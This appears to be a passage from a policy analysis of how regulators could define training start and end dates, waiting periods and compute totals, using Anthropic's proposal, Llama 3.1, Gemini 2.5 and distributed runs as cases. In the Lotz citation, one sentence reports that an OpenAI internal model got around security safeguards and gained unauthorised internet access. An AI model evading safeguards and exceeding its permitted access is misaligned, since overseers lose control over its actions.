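*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), which considers policies for the AI Futures Project's approach, gives a second definition that handles both cases. A company could use models of a certain age, or models no more capable than the ones it had trained that long ago. The table-formatting version would pass, but the heavily retrained one wouldn't. The paper also describes a "freeze", which sets a fixed capability level above which companies can't use models for AI research, regardless of when the models were trained.

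The drawback is that the regulator has to measure capability. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, with some tests kept private so that companies can't train for them. Amodei's and Anthropic's versions need some measurement of this kind anyway, since each covers only models that are better than earlier ones. Under a loose reading of "significantly greater", a developer could release ten small improvements and never trigger a wait.

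SB 27 exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP from its waiting period, and its supporters see this exemption as one of its two main weaknesses. Lifland and colleagues think training methods are probably improving fast enough for a new model below the threshold to outperform larger models that have already waited several months. A company could then do its research with new small models, and the rule would barely affect it. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Unless that happens, a developer near the threshold would have to track both total training compute, which determines whether there is a waiting period, and the date of the last weight change, which determines when it ends.

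Outside users are another way around a wait, because SB 27 and Anthropic's commitment restrict only what the developer does with its own model. A startup could use a newly released model for AI research straight away, and Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the developer. A "uniform" lag, as elifland and romeo call it, would also delay the model's release to customers. That would prevent outside users from doing such research during the wait, but the developer would lose revenue in that time.

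### What Anthropic has specified

Anthropic has said that its waiting period lasts 14 days, and has described roughly which models it covers and what it rules out. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during this period, and that Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

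The commitment's wording doesn't make clear when training ends. "After training" most naturally means after all training, including post-training, so the wait in the example would last until 24 May. An engineer who counts only pretraining as training could end the wait on 15 March. It is also unclear whether a later fine-tune starts another 14-day wait, whether checkpoints are off limits before training ends, and how the company will decide that a model advances the frontier.

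The distinction between safety research and capabilities research may cause as much trouble as the date training ends, although an outsider can at least look up the date. Suppose staff use the new model on day three to build a tool that finds errors in training code. The tool makes the next model both safer and faster to train.

These gaps are acceptable in a voluntary trial, which could help close them. If Anthropic published the dates on which pretraining ended, the weights last changed and capabilities research with the model began, lawmakers would have a real example on which to base a definition. Outsiders may already be able to check these dates, since Amodei reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are independent but have roughly the access of an employee. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also propose that auditors use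 verified records of computer use to confirm that companies observe their waiting periods.

### How much delay a wait would cause

A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days per model, because the developer keeps doing research with the model it already had. Suppose the new model would make research go 20% faster than the old one. In 60 days with the old model, the developer does work that would take 50 days with the new one, so the wait sets it back ten days. If the new model would double the pace, the same wait sets it back 30 days. A wait therefore has little effect while AI contributes modestly to research, and a larger effect once each model speeds up research much more than the last. The delay also recurs with every new model, so the total can exceed the length of a single wait.

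Gould and Bostock estimated the total delay with the AI Futures Project's latest model of takeoff. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They give the same explanation for the small effect, which is that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

Lifland reports figures for two earlier milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

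| Wait | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |
| Source | Lifland | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |

The two sets of numbers agree fairly well, but both come from the same group's modelling, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland's numbers are medians of very wide distributions. For the longer wait, he also assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, and he calls these assumptions generous. Amodei's proposal covers only significant improvements, and no legislature could pass it by January, so its effect would probably be smaller than the table suggests.

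These estimates all also depend on how the end of training is defined. They assume that a trained model sits unused for research during the wait. In the example timeline, a 60-day wait that starts on 1 March expires before the finished model exists. It could prevent only research with unfinished checkpoints, and most of the 126 days would disappear.

One result slightly favours short waits. In Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days, and each day of a 60-day wait delays it by 2.1. The difference is small, and I wouldn't expect it to hold in a different model.

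### Whether the waits are too short

By Amodei's own standard, the proposed waits seem too short. In his first essay on pacing, in September, he argued that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. As Gould and Bostock point out, the waits wouldn't provide that much time. The 126 days of waiting are about a third of a year. But the waiting period is only one of five principles in his plan, which would also let the government block the training or release of dangerous models.

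Häggström is much harsher about the 14 days. He supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond Anthropic's control, and that all progress stops during each wait. Even then, the company would gain only 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers these assumptions favourable to Anthropic, and the takeoff model supports this, since its estimate of the gain is less than half as long. Häggström also objects that Amodei wants a longer wait in law but won't adopt it without assurance that competitors will too. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any delay it can get, unconditionally.

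Lifland also wants a longer wait, but he is more positive about the 14-day one. He calls its effect "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. His larger disagreement is about what any wait could achieve, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the US should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

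Amodei gives both practical and competitive reasons for starting with a short delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), he said that the company may increase the number of days over time, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. Parekh reports him saying that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If only one company waited 90 days, it could lose most of its lead. Amodei thinks that would be bad for safety, because a leading company has more power to influence others to adopt good practices.

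The disagreement with Häggström is about whether one company's delay makes the world safer if its rivals carry on. The estimates above can't settle that, but they suggest that a 14-day delay is too short to matter much by itself. The better argument for the delay is that it lets a company learn how a waiting period works before a law requires one.

Lawmakers may not have long to learn from the trial. SB 27's wait would take effect on 1 April 2027, and one member of the AI Futures Project gives May 2027 as his median date for AI that matches the best human AI researchers. His colleagues' medians are later in 2027. They worry that the bill offers "too little slowdown, too late", and they call its definition of the wait good but somewhat vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB: California Bills AB 1 and SB 27*, supports the bill for similar reasons of urgency, but says that a year earlier he would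 have been too worried about poor implementation to support it.

### When training begins

Anthropic's other recent delay raises the same difficulty at the start of training. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

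Such a delay runs from a planned start to an actual one. An outsider would struggle to confirm its length because, although the company's computers keep records of the actual start, the planned start exists only in internal schedules, which companies frequently revise.

The actual start of training can also be hard to identify. Developers run small trials before a large pretraining run, typically two to six weeks before it by Erben and colleagues' estimate. A company could therefore spend a six-week delay using its chips to run trials for the model it had postponed. There may also be false starts, if engineers train the full-size model for a few days, find a fault and begin again. If the new model starts from a checkpoint of an older one, part of its pretraining took place long before anyone planned it.

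Delaying the start doesn't necessarily delay the finish by the same amount. Suppose a developer planned a 90-day run from 20 November to 18 February but starts on 1 January. With the same chips and methods, it would finish on 1 April. To finish on 18 February, it would need nearly twice as many chips, which it probably doesn't have, but its researchers may recover some of the time by using the extra six weeks to improve their methods. Lifland estimates that the pause, with research continuing throughout, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. By the same modelling, a 14-day wait that a company kept up throughout takeoff would delay them considerably more than a single six-week pause.

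Anthropic and OpenAI have both postponed training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. "Delayed training" could mean that OpenAI put off a new pretraining run, or that it stopped reinforcement learning on a model it had already pretrained. These delays would have quite different effects on the date a model's training ends.

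So far these are voluntary decisions, and the exact day has no legal effect. That would change under Amodei's plan, because he also wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they "commence training" a frontier model or begin using one internally. A regulator could define the start of training as the first computation whose results remain in the final weights. This definition works well for a record written afterwards, since it includes a trial run that became the final model and excludes one that engineers discarded. But nobody knows before training begins which trial will become the model, so for an assessment due by then, the regulator would need an event that the developer can foresee, such as the day it commits its chips to the main run.

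## An interrupted training run: Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It is an old model now, but few developers have published as much about how a large run went. Even so, Meta's records don't give a single training time. Pretraining seems to have taken 54, 67, 78 or 89 days, depending on which figure a reader starts from.

### Where the four durations come from

The 54 days come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta's Llama team counted every interruption in "a 54-day snapshot period of pre-training". That period was only part of the run. Even if all 16,384 chips ran throughout it, they would have used 21.2 million accelerator-hours, 69% of the total Meta reports. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) mistakenly write in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that the pretraining "spans 54 days".

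That total is 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. It appears on the model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes of the model. Meta labels the figure "Training Time" and defines it as total GPU time, so what the card calls a time is really accelerator-hours. Dividing by the number of chips turns it into a duration:

30.84 million hours ÷ 16,384 chips ÷ 24 ≈ 78 days

The compute figure gives a different answer. Meta puts pretraining at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its chips each managed about 400 trillion operations per second when 16,384 of them trained on text of ordinary length:

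3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 5.8 million seconds ≈ 67 days

The two results differ mainly because of restarts. Meta seems to have calculated its compute figure by assuming six operations per parameter per token, since 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is 3.79 × 10²⁵. This method doesn't count repeated steps, so the 67 days are close to productive time, while the 78 days also include start-up, crashes and repeated work.

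Restarts explain only part of the gap. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of elapsed time, which would stretch 67 days to 75 at most. Some of the remaining three or four days were probably spent training on very long texts, which needs extra operations that the shortcut leaves out. It is also unclear from the card whether its hours include fine-tuning.

Both calculations assume that Meta used 16,384 chips throughout, but it ran one stage on 8,192. Meta doesn't say how long that stage lasted. If it lasted 21 days, the remaining accelerator-hours would have taken the full cluster another 68 days, for a total of 89, the figure in Epoch AI's records. Meta's total accelerator-hours are therefore consistent with an 89-day run but don't confirm it.

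The EU's documentation form accepts one significant figure, so the four durations would become 50, 70, 80 and 90 days. A regulator who checked Meta's compute figure by multiplying the model card's GPU hours by 400 trillion operations per second would get 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is 17% more than Meta's figure because the speed and the hours cover different periods.

### The 466 interruptions

During the 54 days, the job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta planned 47 of the stops, either to do maintenance such as firmware upgrades or to change the settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected.

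| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU memory (HBM3) | 72 | 17% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a host machine | 32 | 8% |
| All other causes | 78 | 19% |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes 148 of the 419 interruptions to faulty GPUs, which is 35%, but gives the share as 30.1%. The counts add up to 419, while the printed percentages add up to only about 95%, so the percentage is probably the mistake. Correcting it raises the share for all GPU problems from the published 58.7% to 64%.

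If the figure of more than 90% useful time applies to this window, the 466 interruptions took up less than 5.4 days in total, an average of less than 17 minutes each. Software handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

This suggests that a rule based on active time should ignore short stops. A regulator could tell developers to subtract only stops longer than a day. For Meta, the result would differ from a minute-by-minute count by less than 10%, and the company would not have to list 466 stops.

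### One failure, step by step

Suppose a job on 16,384 chips saves a checkpoint at 12:00 and a chip fails at 12:20. Monitoring software detects the failure within a minute. The job stops for ten minutes while the software finds the faulty machine and swaps in a spare. Restarting the programs and loading the checkpoint takes another six minutes. The chips then repeat the 20 minutes of training done since noon, and at 12:57 the model is back where it was at 12:20.

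| Time | Event | Elapsed | Active | Productive | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:20 | Training that the crash wipes out | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | Count |
| 12:20–12:21 | Chips hang | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | Count |
| 12:21–12:31 | Job stops for repair | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Depends on the record |
| 12:31–12:37 | Restart and reload | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | Count |
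| 12:37–12:57 | Repeated training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Count |
| Total | | 57 minutes | 47 minutes | 20 minutes | 12,800 or 15,600 |

The total accelerator-hours depend on whether the developer counts them from job logs, which exclude the repair time because no job was running, or from a bill for reserved chips, which includes it.

These durations are realistic for a fault that produces a clear error message. According to Wan and colleagues, detecting such a fault takes about a minute, and finding the faulty machine takes two to 15 minutes. Silent faults take much longer. A job that hangs may produce no output until a timer expires after 30 or 60 minutes, and ByteDance's engineers once spent more than an hour and a half manually diagnosing a hang. They needed over eight hours of tests to find chips that were returning wrong results without reporting an error. The scheduler lists a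 hung job as running, so active time can include hours in which no training happened.

A restarted job also runs slowly at first. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an American developer, describes a pretraining run on 6,144 chips that had to recover from 103 interruptions. The median time to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes, but the chips took a median of 50 minutes to get back to 95% of their normal speed. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it had fully recovered its speed.

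Reflection counts this slow period as productive time and records the loss as lower utilisation, which averaged 18% instead of the 21% the chips reached at full speed. Multiplying the productive hours by 21% would overstate Beam's training compute by about a sixth.

### What engineers count as productive

Engineers usually report productive time as a share of elapsed time, under names such as "goodput" or "effective training time ratio", but they don't all define it the same way. Meta researchers concede in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) that the definition of productive runtime is "open to interpretation". Their measure treats retraining after a crash as unproductive and counts time spent waiting for chips as part of elapsed time, which some other definitions leave out.

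In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), Google engineers split the measure in two. They record how much of the time a job has all the chips it needs, and how much of that time it makes progress. The split would help a regulator distinguish a shortage of chips from a fault in the job.

Repeated work is harder to classify. Reflection counts the time spent on steps that remain in the final model, so in the 12:20 crash it would count only the second pass through the data. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026), which covers models that choose what users see, counts only time spent on new training data, so it would count only the first pass. Both methods give 20 minutes here, but their totals can differ greatly when a developer changes the data before repeating the work.

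In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating attempts, and the weights change only when other chips learn from them. This raises the question of whether generating attempts counts as training time. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) counts both activities as effective training time. The choice greatly affects the number of accelerator-hours. Reflection ran reinforcement learning on roughly 10,500 chips for about four weeks, longer than Beam's pretraining. For every chip that updated the weights, between 3.9 and 5.4 were generating attempts. Counting all the chips gives about 7 million accelerator-hours, while counting only those that updated the weights gives between 1.1 and 1.4 million.

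### How much time large jobs lose now

The productive share of training time has risen since Llama 3.1, at least on clusters of similar size. Wan and colleagues report that up to 97% of elapsed time was productive in a three-month ByteDance job on 9,600 chips. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, keeps spare machines ready and removes a whole group of suspect machines without first finding out which one is broken. It can also save a checkpoint after every step while slowing training by less than 1%, so a crash loses very little work.

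Meta has also improved since Llama 3.1. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% to 97% effective time for a recurring job on about 32,000 chips, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The Llama 3.1 figures work out to about 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight chips per server and a full cluster throughout the 54 days.

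Larger clusters cancel out much of this progress. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes and take up to ten minutes to restart, leaving eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. They propose dividing the chips into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall to three minutes, which they estimate raises effective training time to 80%.

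| Training job | Chips | Productive share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | More than 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 | Up to 97% |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, every chip restarts | About 100,000 | 44% (estimate) |
| Meta, only the affected group restarts | About 100,000 | 80% (estimate) |
| Beam, whole pretraining run | 6,144 | 77% |
| Beam, last fifth of the steps | 6,144 | 92% |

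Beam was trained on a small cluster, but its share of productive time was only 77%. Reflection was training its first open-weight model, and the share rose to 92% after it relaunched the job with fixes collected during the run. Reflection also used a strict definition of productive time, which may explain part of the gap with ByteDance's 97%. A regulator therefore shouldn't estimate productive time by subtracting a standard percentage from elapsed time.

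Meta's method also complicates active time. If one of ten groups drops out, a tenth of the chips stop training while the job continues. Active time then equals elapsed time, and multiplying it by the size of the cluster overstates the accelerator-hours.

### Long pauses

A deliberate pause can last far longer than any of these failures. If a developer lends the chips to another project for a month mid-run, that month adds to elapsed time but not to active time, and a bill for the cluster would include the other project's hours.

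Reflection documented a short pause of this kind in Beam's pretraining, which lasted 21.9 days. The cluster did other work for 1.7 of those days, so the company also gives an "effective duration" of 20.2 days. Productive time was 77% of the longer duration and about 83% of the shorter one. Publishing both durations and explaining the difference is a good model for a disclosure rule, because readers can choose the number they need.

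Some post-training also has built-in pauses. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.1 in six rounds and collected new human judgements of the model's answers for each round. If training stops while people make those judgements, the elapsed time includes the time they take as well as the computing time.

During a pause, an outsider can't tell whether training has ended. The developer may not know either, if it is waiting for test results to decide whether to continue. This is another reason to base a waiting period on a declared freeze and to treat any later training as a new version.

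### Returning to an old checkpoint

Suppose that on day 70 of a planned 90-day run, staff find that all the data since day 40 was faulty. They go back to the checkpoint from day 40, correct the data and train for another 50 days. Elapsed and active time are both 120 days. Productive time is 90 days by Reflection's definition, because 30 days of training were discarded. It could be 120 days by the new-data definition, because the corrected data is also new. A compute estimate based on chips and hours would be a third higher than one based on the tokens that contributed to the final model.

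Productive time can therefore fall during a run. The developer in this example could truthfully have reported 70 productive days the day before the discovery and 40 the day after. A regulator who wants figures during training should ask for elapsed or active time, which never decrease.

Published examples of such long rollbacks are rare, but faults can stay hidden for a while. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Meta seems to have had less trouble with Llama 3.1. It saw few sudden jumps in the error and didn't have to intervene to correct them. When it found that some of its data was of lower quality, it used less of that data from then on.

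Short rollbacks can be deliberate. After changing their code, ByteDance's engineers sometimes roll back several steps to check that the new version reproduces the old results exactly. Repeating those steps doesn't advance the training.

### When a restart becomes a new run

A change in settings can't be enough to start a new training run, because developers change settings all the time. While training Llama 3.1, Meta raised the batch size from 4 million to 16 million tokens, lengthened the training texts in six stages, and added more mathematics, non-English text and recent web pages. Over three months on ByteDance's platform, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data, 17% of all incidents.

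They also use "run" for each stretch between restarts, and so count 28 runs in ten days of training one model. This definition suits engineers studying failures, but it would be useless in a law, because Llama 3.1 would have had more than 460 runs in 54 days, most lasting a few hours.

A better test is whether the restarted job loads weights from the earlier training. If it does, and those weights lead to the final model, the job is part of the same run, whatever else has changed. A job that starts again from random weights begins a new run, and the old one is an abandoned attempt. Whether to count the abandoned attempt's accelerator-hours is a separate question. Reflection uses a similar idea when it describes changing the number of training chips during reinforcement learning "within the same training lineage". An inspector could check the lineage using saved checkpoints and logs of which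 checkpoint each job loaded.

The test is hard to apply to models that branch. Meta split off a copy of Llama 3.1 partway through pretraining and trained it on another trillion tokens, mostly computer code. The copy shares its early training with the main model, so adding the two training times would count the shared period twice. Meta also averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions at each stage of post-training. If those versions trained at the same time, the sum of their training times would be longer than the time that passed. Counting each calendar day once avoids both problems.

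Counting a model's whole lineage can also overstate its training time. If a developer builds each model from the weights of the last, the latest run could appear to have begun with the company's first model. The EU and Epoch AI avoid part of this problem by leaving out the training of another developer's published model, but that doesn't help with a company's own unreleased checkpoints. A regulator could ask for both the date of the first computation that contributed to the final weights and the date training resumed after the last long stop, for example one of three months or more. For a model built in 40 days from a two-year-old checkpoint, these dates would show both how long ago training began and how long the recent work took.

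## Training spread across several clusters

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on one cluster, so a single set of logs could show when the run started and stopped. Some developers now train one model in several places at once, and each site keeps its own logs.

Developers spread training across several clusters mainly because of power. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to supply at one location. It lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the largest clusters are now outgrowing single data centres.

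Kryś and colleagues use the term "distributed training" for runs in which one organisation coordinates distant clusters. In decentralised training, outside contributors supply the chips and no central body coordinates them. A regulator can ask the organiser of a distributed run for the whole timeline, but a fully decentralised run might have no organiser to ask.

### Why one clock isn't enough

On a conventional cluster, every chip finishes step 5,000 before any chip starts step 5,001, so the step number works as a shared clock. Keeping chips synchronized this way is difficult over slow connections. Developers can instead let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then combine the copies.

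*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google method that removes the waiting altogether. Each group of chips trains at its own speed, while a central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready and sends back a combined model. The groups have completed different numbers of steps by the end of training. Each group therefore keeps a "vector clock", a list of its own step number and the latest step number it knows for every other group.

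As with Meta's separate groups of chips, active time is then a poor measure of how much work the chips did. The researchers simulated failures on 2.4 million chips. When all the chips had to work in step, training was running 42% of the time and 40% of the cluster's capacity did useful work. With eight independent groups, at least one was training 99% of the time, but only 80% of the capacity did useful work.

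In another experiment, Douillard and colleagues raised the number of groups from four to 16 for parts of the training. Training finished in 62% of the original time with the same total compute. A developer who borrowed spare chips at night could shorten a 100-day run to 62 days this way.

### Gemini 2.5: several data centres, one controller

Google trained the models described in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) on groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres. The groups worked in step, and a single program controlled every chip.

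Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 training run several times an hour. On earlier systems, each failure could stop training for ten minutes or more while the job waited for healthy machines. For Gemini 2.5, the software dropped the affected "slice" of chips, and training resumed after tens of seconds at about 97% of normal speed until the slice recovered.

Google reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. Roughly half of the remainder went to these reconfigurations and half to rare cases where the software couldn't adapt. About 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging. If those steps took as long as the others, the share of time spent on work that Google kept was

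0.934 × 0.955 ≈ 89%

A 100-day run with these figures would have about 89 productive days. Google's description of its training infrastructure omits the length of the run and the number of data centres, so outsiders can't convert the percentages into days.

Because one program controlled everything, Google could date the start and end of training from a central log. To calculate accelerator-hours, it would also need a record of how many chips were working, since that number changed several times an hour.

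### INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2: sites that come and go

The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on machines from 30 contributors. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), the run used up to eight data centres on three continents. It began with four machines and grew to as many as 14, each with eight H100 chips.

Each machine trained alone for about 38 minutes before exchanging updates with the others. The exchange took a median of 103 seconds when all the machines were in the US and 469 seconds when they were spread around the world. The machines therefore spent 96% of their time computing in the first case and 83% in the second.

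Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues give the duration as 42 days, from 10 October to 22 November, but those dates are 43 days apart. The one-day difference doesn't matter here, but a fixed waiting period would need exact start and end times.

The chips reached 36% to 41% of their peak speed. These figures already include the time lost to exchanging updates, because the machines reached 43% without any exchanges, and 83% of that is about 36%. An auditor who multiplied elapsed time by both 83% and 36% would count the same loss twice and underestimate compute by 17%.

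Ignoring the changing number of machines causes a larger error. If all 112 chips had trained for the full 42 days, the compute would have been

112 × 42 × 86,400 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.36 ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the shortcut of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 10²² FLOP. This is below the EU's usual threshold for a general-purpose model, 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying the largest size of the cluster by the length of the run would wrongly put INTELLECT-1 above the threshold.

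Changes at one site could also stop training elsewhere. When a new machine joined, the others usually paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. When four of 12 machines dropped out at once, Prime Intellect went back to a checkpoint.

It is harder to tell how long INTELLECT-2 took to train. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes "multiple training runs" over two weeks, including two main experiments. Two weeks is the length of the whole project, so it is only an upper limit on the length of either main run. The team gave QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, more reinforcement learning. A trusted cluster updated the weights while outside contributors generated answers for the model to learn from. The report thanks 18 contributors by name but doesn't count their sites. It describes idle time on the training chips as minimal but doesn't give a percentage.

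In more recent projects, machines have joined and left many more times. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer chips, trained the Pluralis-8B model over 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, or about one change every 45 minutes.

### Four ways to combine the records

Suppose a developer trains a model at two sites. Site A has 10,000 chips and trains on days 1 to 60 and 101 to 110. Site B has 20,000 chips and trains on days 31 to 90.

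| Days | Chips at Site A | Chips at Site B | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 10,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| 31–60 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 900,000 |
| 61–90 | 0 | 20,000 | 600,000 |
| 91–100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101–110 | 10,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Total | | | 1,900,000 |

These records give four different answers to how long training took.

| Measure | Calculation | Answer | Main regulatory use |
|---|---|---|---|
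| First start to last stop | Day 1 to day 110 | 110 days | Waiting periods and reports of elapsed time |
| Time when any site was active | 90 + 10 | 100 days | Monitoring a run and identifying pauses |
| Sum of site-days | 70 + 60 | 130 site-days | Planning inspections |
| Chip-days | 70 × 10,000 + 60 × 20,000 | 1.9 million chip-days | Checking training compute |

The first measure is elapsed time. To calculate when a waiting period ends, a regulator needs only the date training finished, but that date has to account for every site. If the regulator looked only at Site B, the larger one, a 60-day wait would end on day 150 instead of day 170.

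The second measure is active time. It needs a minimum number of chips, because otherwise time would count as active even if a single machine were training and the rest were idle. The choice of minimum makes a large difference. Here, counting only days when at least half of the peak number of chips (15,000) are training reduces the measured time from 100 days to 60.

The number of site-days depends on what counts as a site. If Site B has two buildings and the rule counts each one, the total rises from 130 to 190, although the training has not changed. For INTELLECT-1, a regulator could have counted data centres, machines or contributors. Site-days help estimate how many daily logs inspectors have to examine, but they are a poor measure of training time.

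Chip-days, which the EU's form calls hardware days, are the right figure for checking compute. Multiplying all 30,000 chips by 110 days would give 3.3 million chip-days, which is 74% too high. Using only the 100 active days would still give a figure 58% too high. The European Commission's period-by-period calculation avoids this error.

A regulator who could ask for only two of these figures should probably choose the first-to-last duration and chip-days. The period-by-period table would be better still, since anyone can calculate all four from it.

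### Different chips and unused work

Chip-days are comparable only if the chips are similar. In one experiment, Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips, and the slowest group ran 18% slower than the fastest. A developer should list chip-days separately for each chip type so that an auditor can apply the right speed to each. Even the type can be uncertain, as the researchers write that half of the groups used TPU v5e chips but list TPU v6e in the caption to their results.

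Some sites also do work that the developer never uses. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which anyone with suitable hardware could take part. An automatic check scored the contributors' updates and selected at most 20 in each round. On average, 24.4 contributors were active but only 16.9 had their updates used. If all contributors had the same number of chips, counting every active contributor would give a total 44% higher than counting only those whose updates were used.

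The larger total better describes the resources the run consumed, while the smaller one is closer to the compute behind the finished model. The Commission counts discarded synthetic data towards its threshold but doesn't say how to treat rejected updates. Until it does, a provider should report both totals.

### Clusters that generate training data

INTELLECT-2 used about four times as much compute to generate answers as to update the model, so counting only the cluster that updated the model would miss roughly four-fifths of the total.

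The two kinds of cluster also work on different versions of the model. Prime Intellect took 14 minutes on average to send new weights to its contributors, so they generated answers with weights at least two steps old.

Suppose one cluster generates answers on days 1 to 50 and another updates the weights on days 11 to 60. Training took 50 days if only the updates count, and 60 if generation counts too. A sensible rule would include both clusters in training compute but end the training period at the last update, because generating answers can't change the weights.

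The records need to label each job, since a cluster generating answers for training can look much like one generating answers for customers. A developer might use the same chips for both on the same day.

### Models trained in parts and merged

Like Meta with Llama 3.1, Prime Intellect merged several versions of INTELLECT-1. After pretraining, the company's partners and staff fine-tuned the model in 16 separate runs, trained it on human preferences in eight more, and then merged candidate models 16 times. The final model's timeline should include every version that contributed to it and list rejected candidates separately.

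Merging models can also change the weights after training ends. If one site finishes a mathematics model on day 60, another finishes a programming model on day 90, and the developer merges them on day 120, training ends 30 days before the combined model exists. A 60-day wait should start with the merge, since the combined model may be more capable than either part.

A rule also can't treat the parts as separate runs merely because they trained independently. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 ran independently for 38 minutes at a time, and Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues point out that developers could merge reinforcement-learning models continuously or only at the end. If late merging created separate runs, a developer could stay under a compute threshold by waiting longer to merge the parts. Adding up the compute of all the parts closes this loophole.

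### Rented clusters

If Site B in the earlier example belongs to a cloud company, the developer's own machines hold only Site A's logs. An inspector who saw only those would get the correct elapsed time of 110 days, because training ran at Site A on the first and last days. But the inspector would calculate an active time of 70 days instead of 100, and a total of 700,000 chip-days, which is 37% of the true figure. Correct start and end dates therefore don't show that the records are complete.

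The cloud company can confirm when its customer used the chips, but it may not know what the customer was training or whether other sites were involved. If a developer deliberately split a run between several cloud companies, one of them might detect this from the amount of data its cluster exchanges with outside addresses. Kryś and colleagues think detection would be hard unless cloud companies share information. It is even harder when the clusters exchange data infrequently, and a developer could lengthen the gaps between exchanges on purpose.

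*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that regulators could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. All the open runs described here, however, were far smaller than frontier ones. The problem is easier for a company that wants to comply, because its rental contracts could require the cloud company to keep the relevant logs and show them to an inspector.

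### Records needed to rebuild the timeline

An outsider could reconstruct a run from a fairly short record of each job.

| Information | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Run identifier, identical at every site | Finds all the jobs behind one model |
| Site and holder of the original log | Shows who can confirm the record |
| Start and stop times in UTC | Places all the sites on one timeline |
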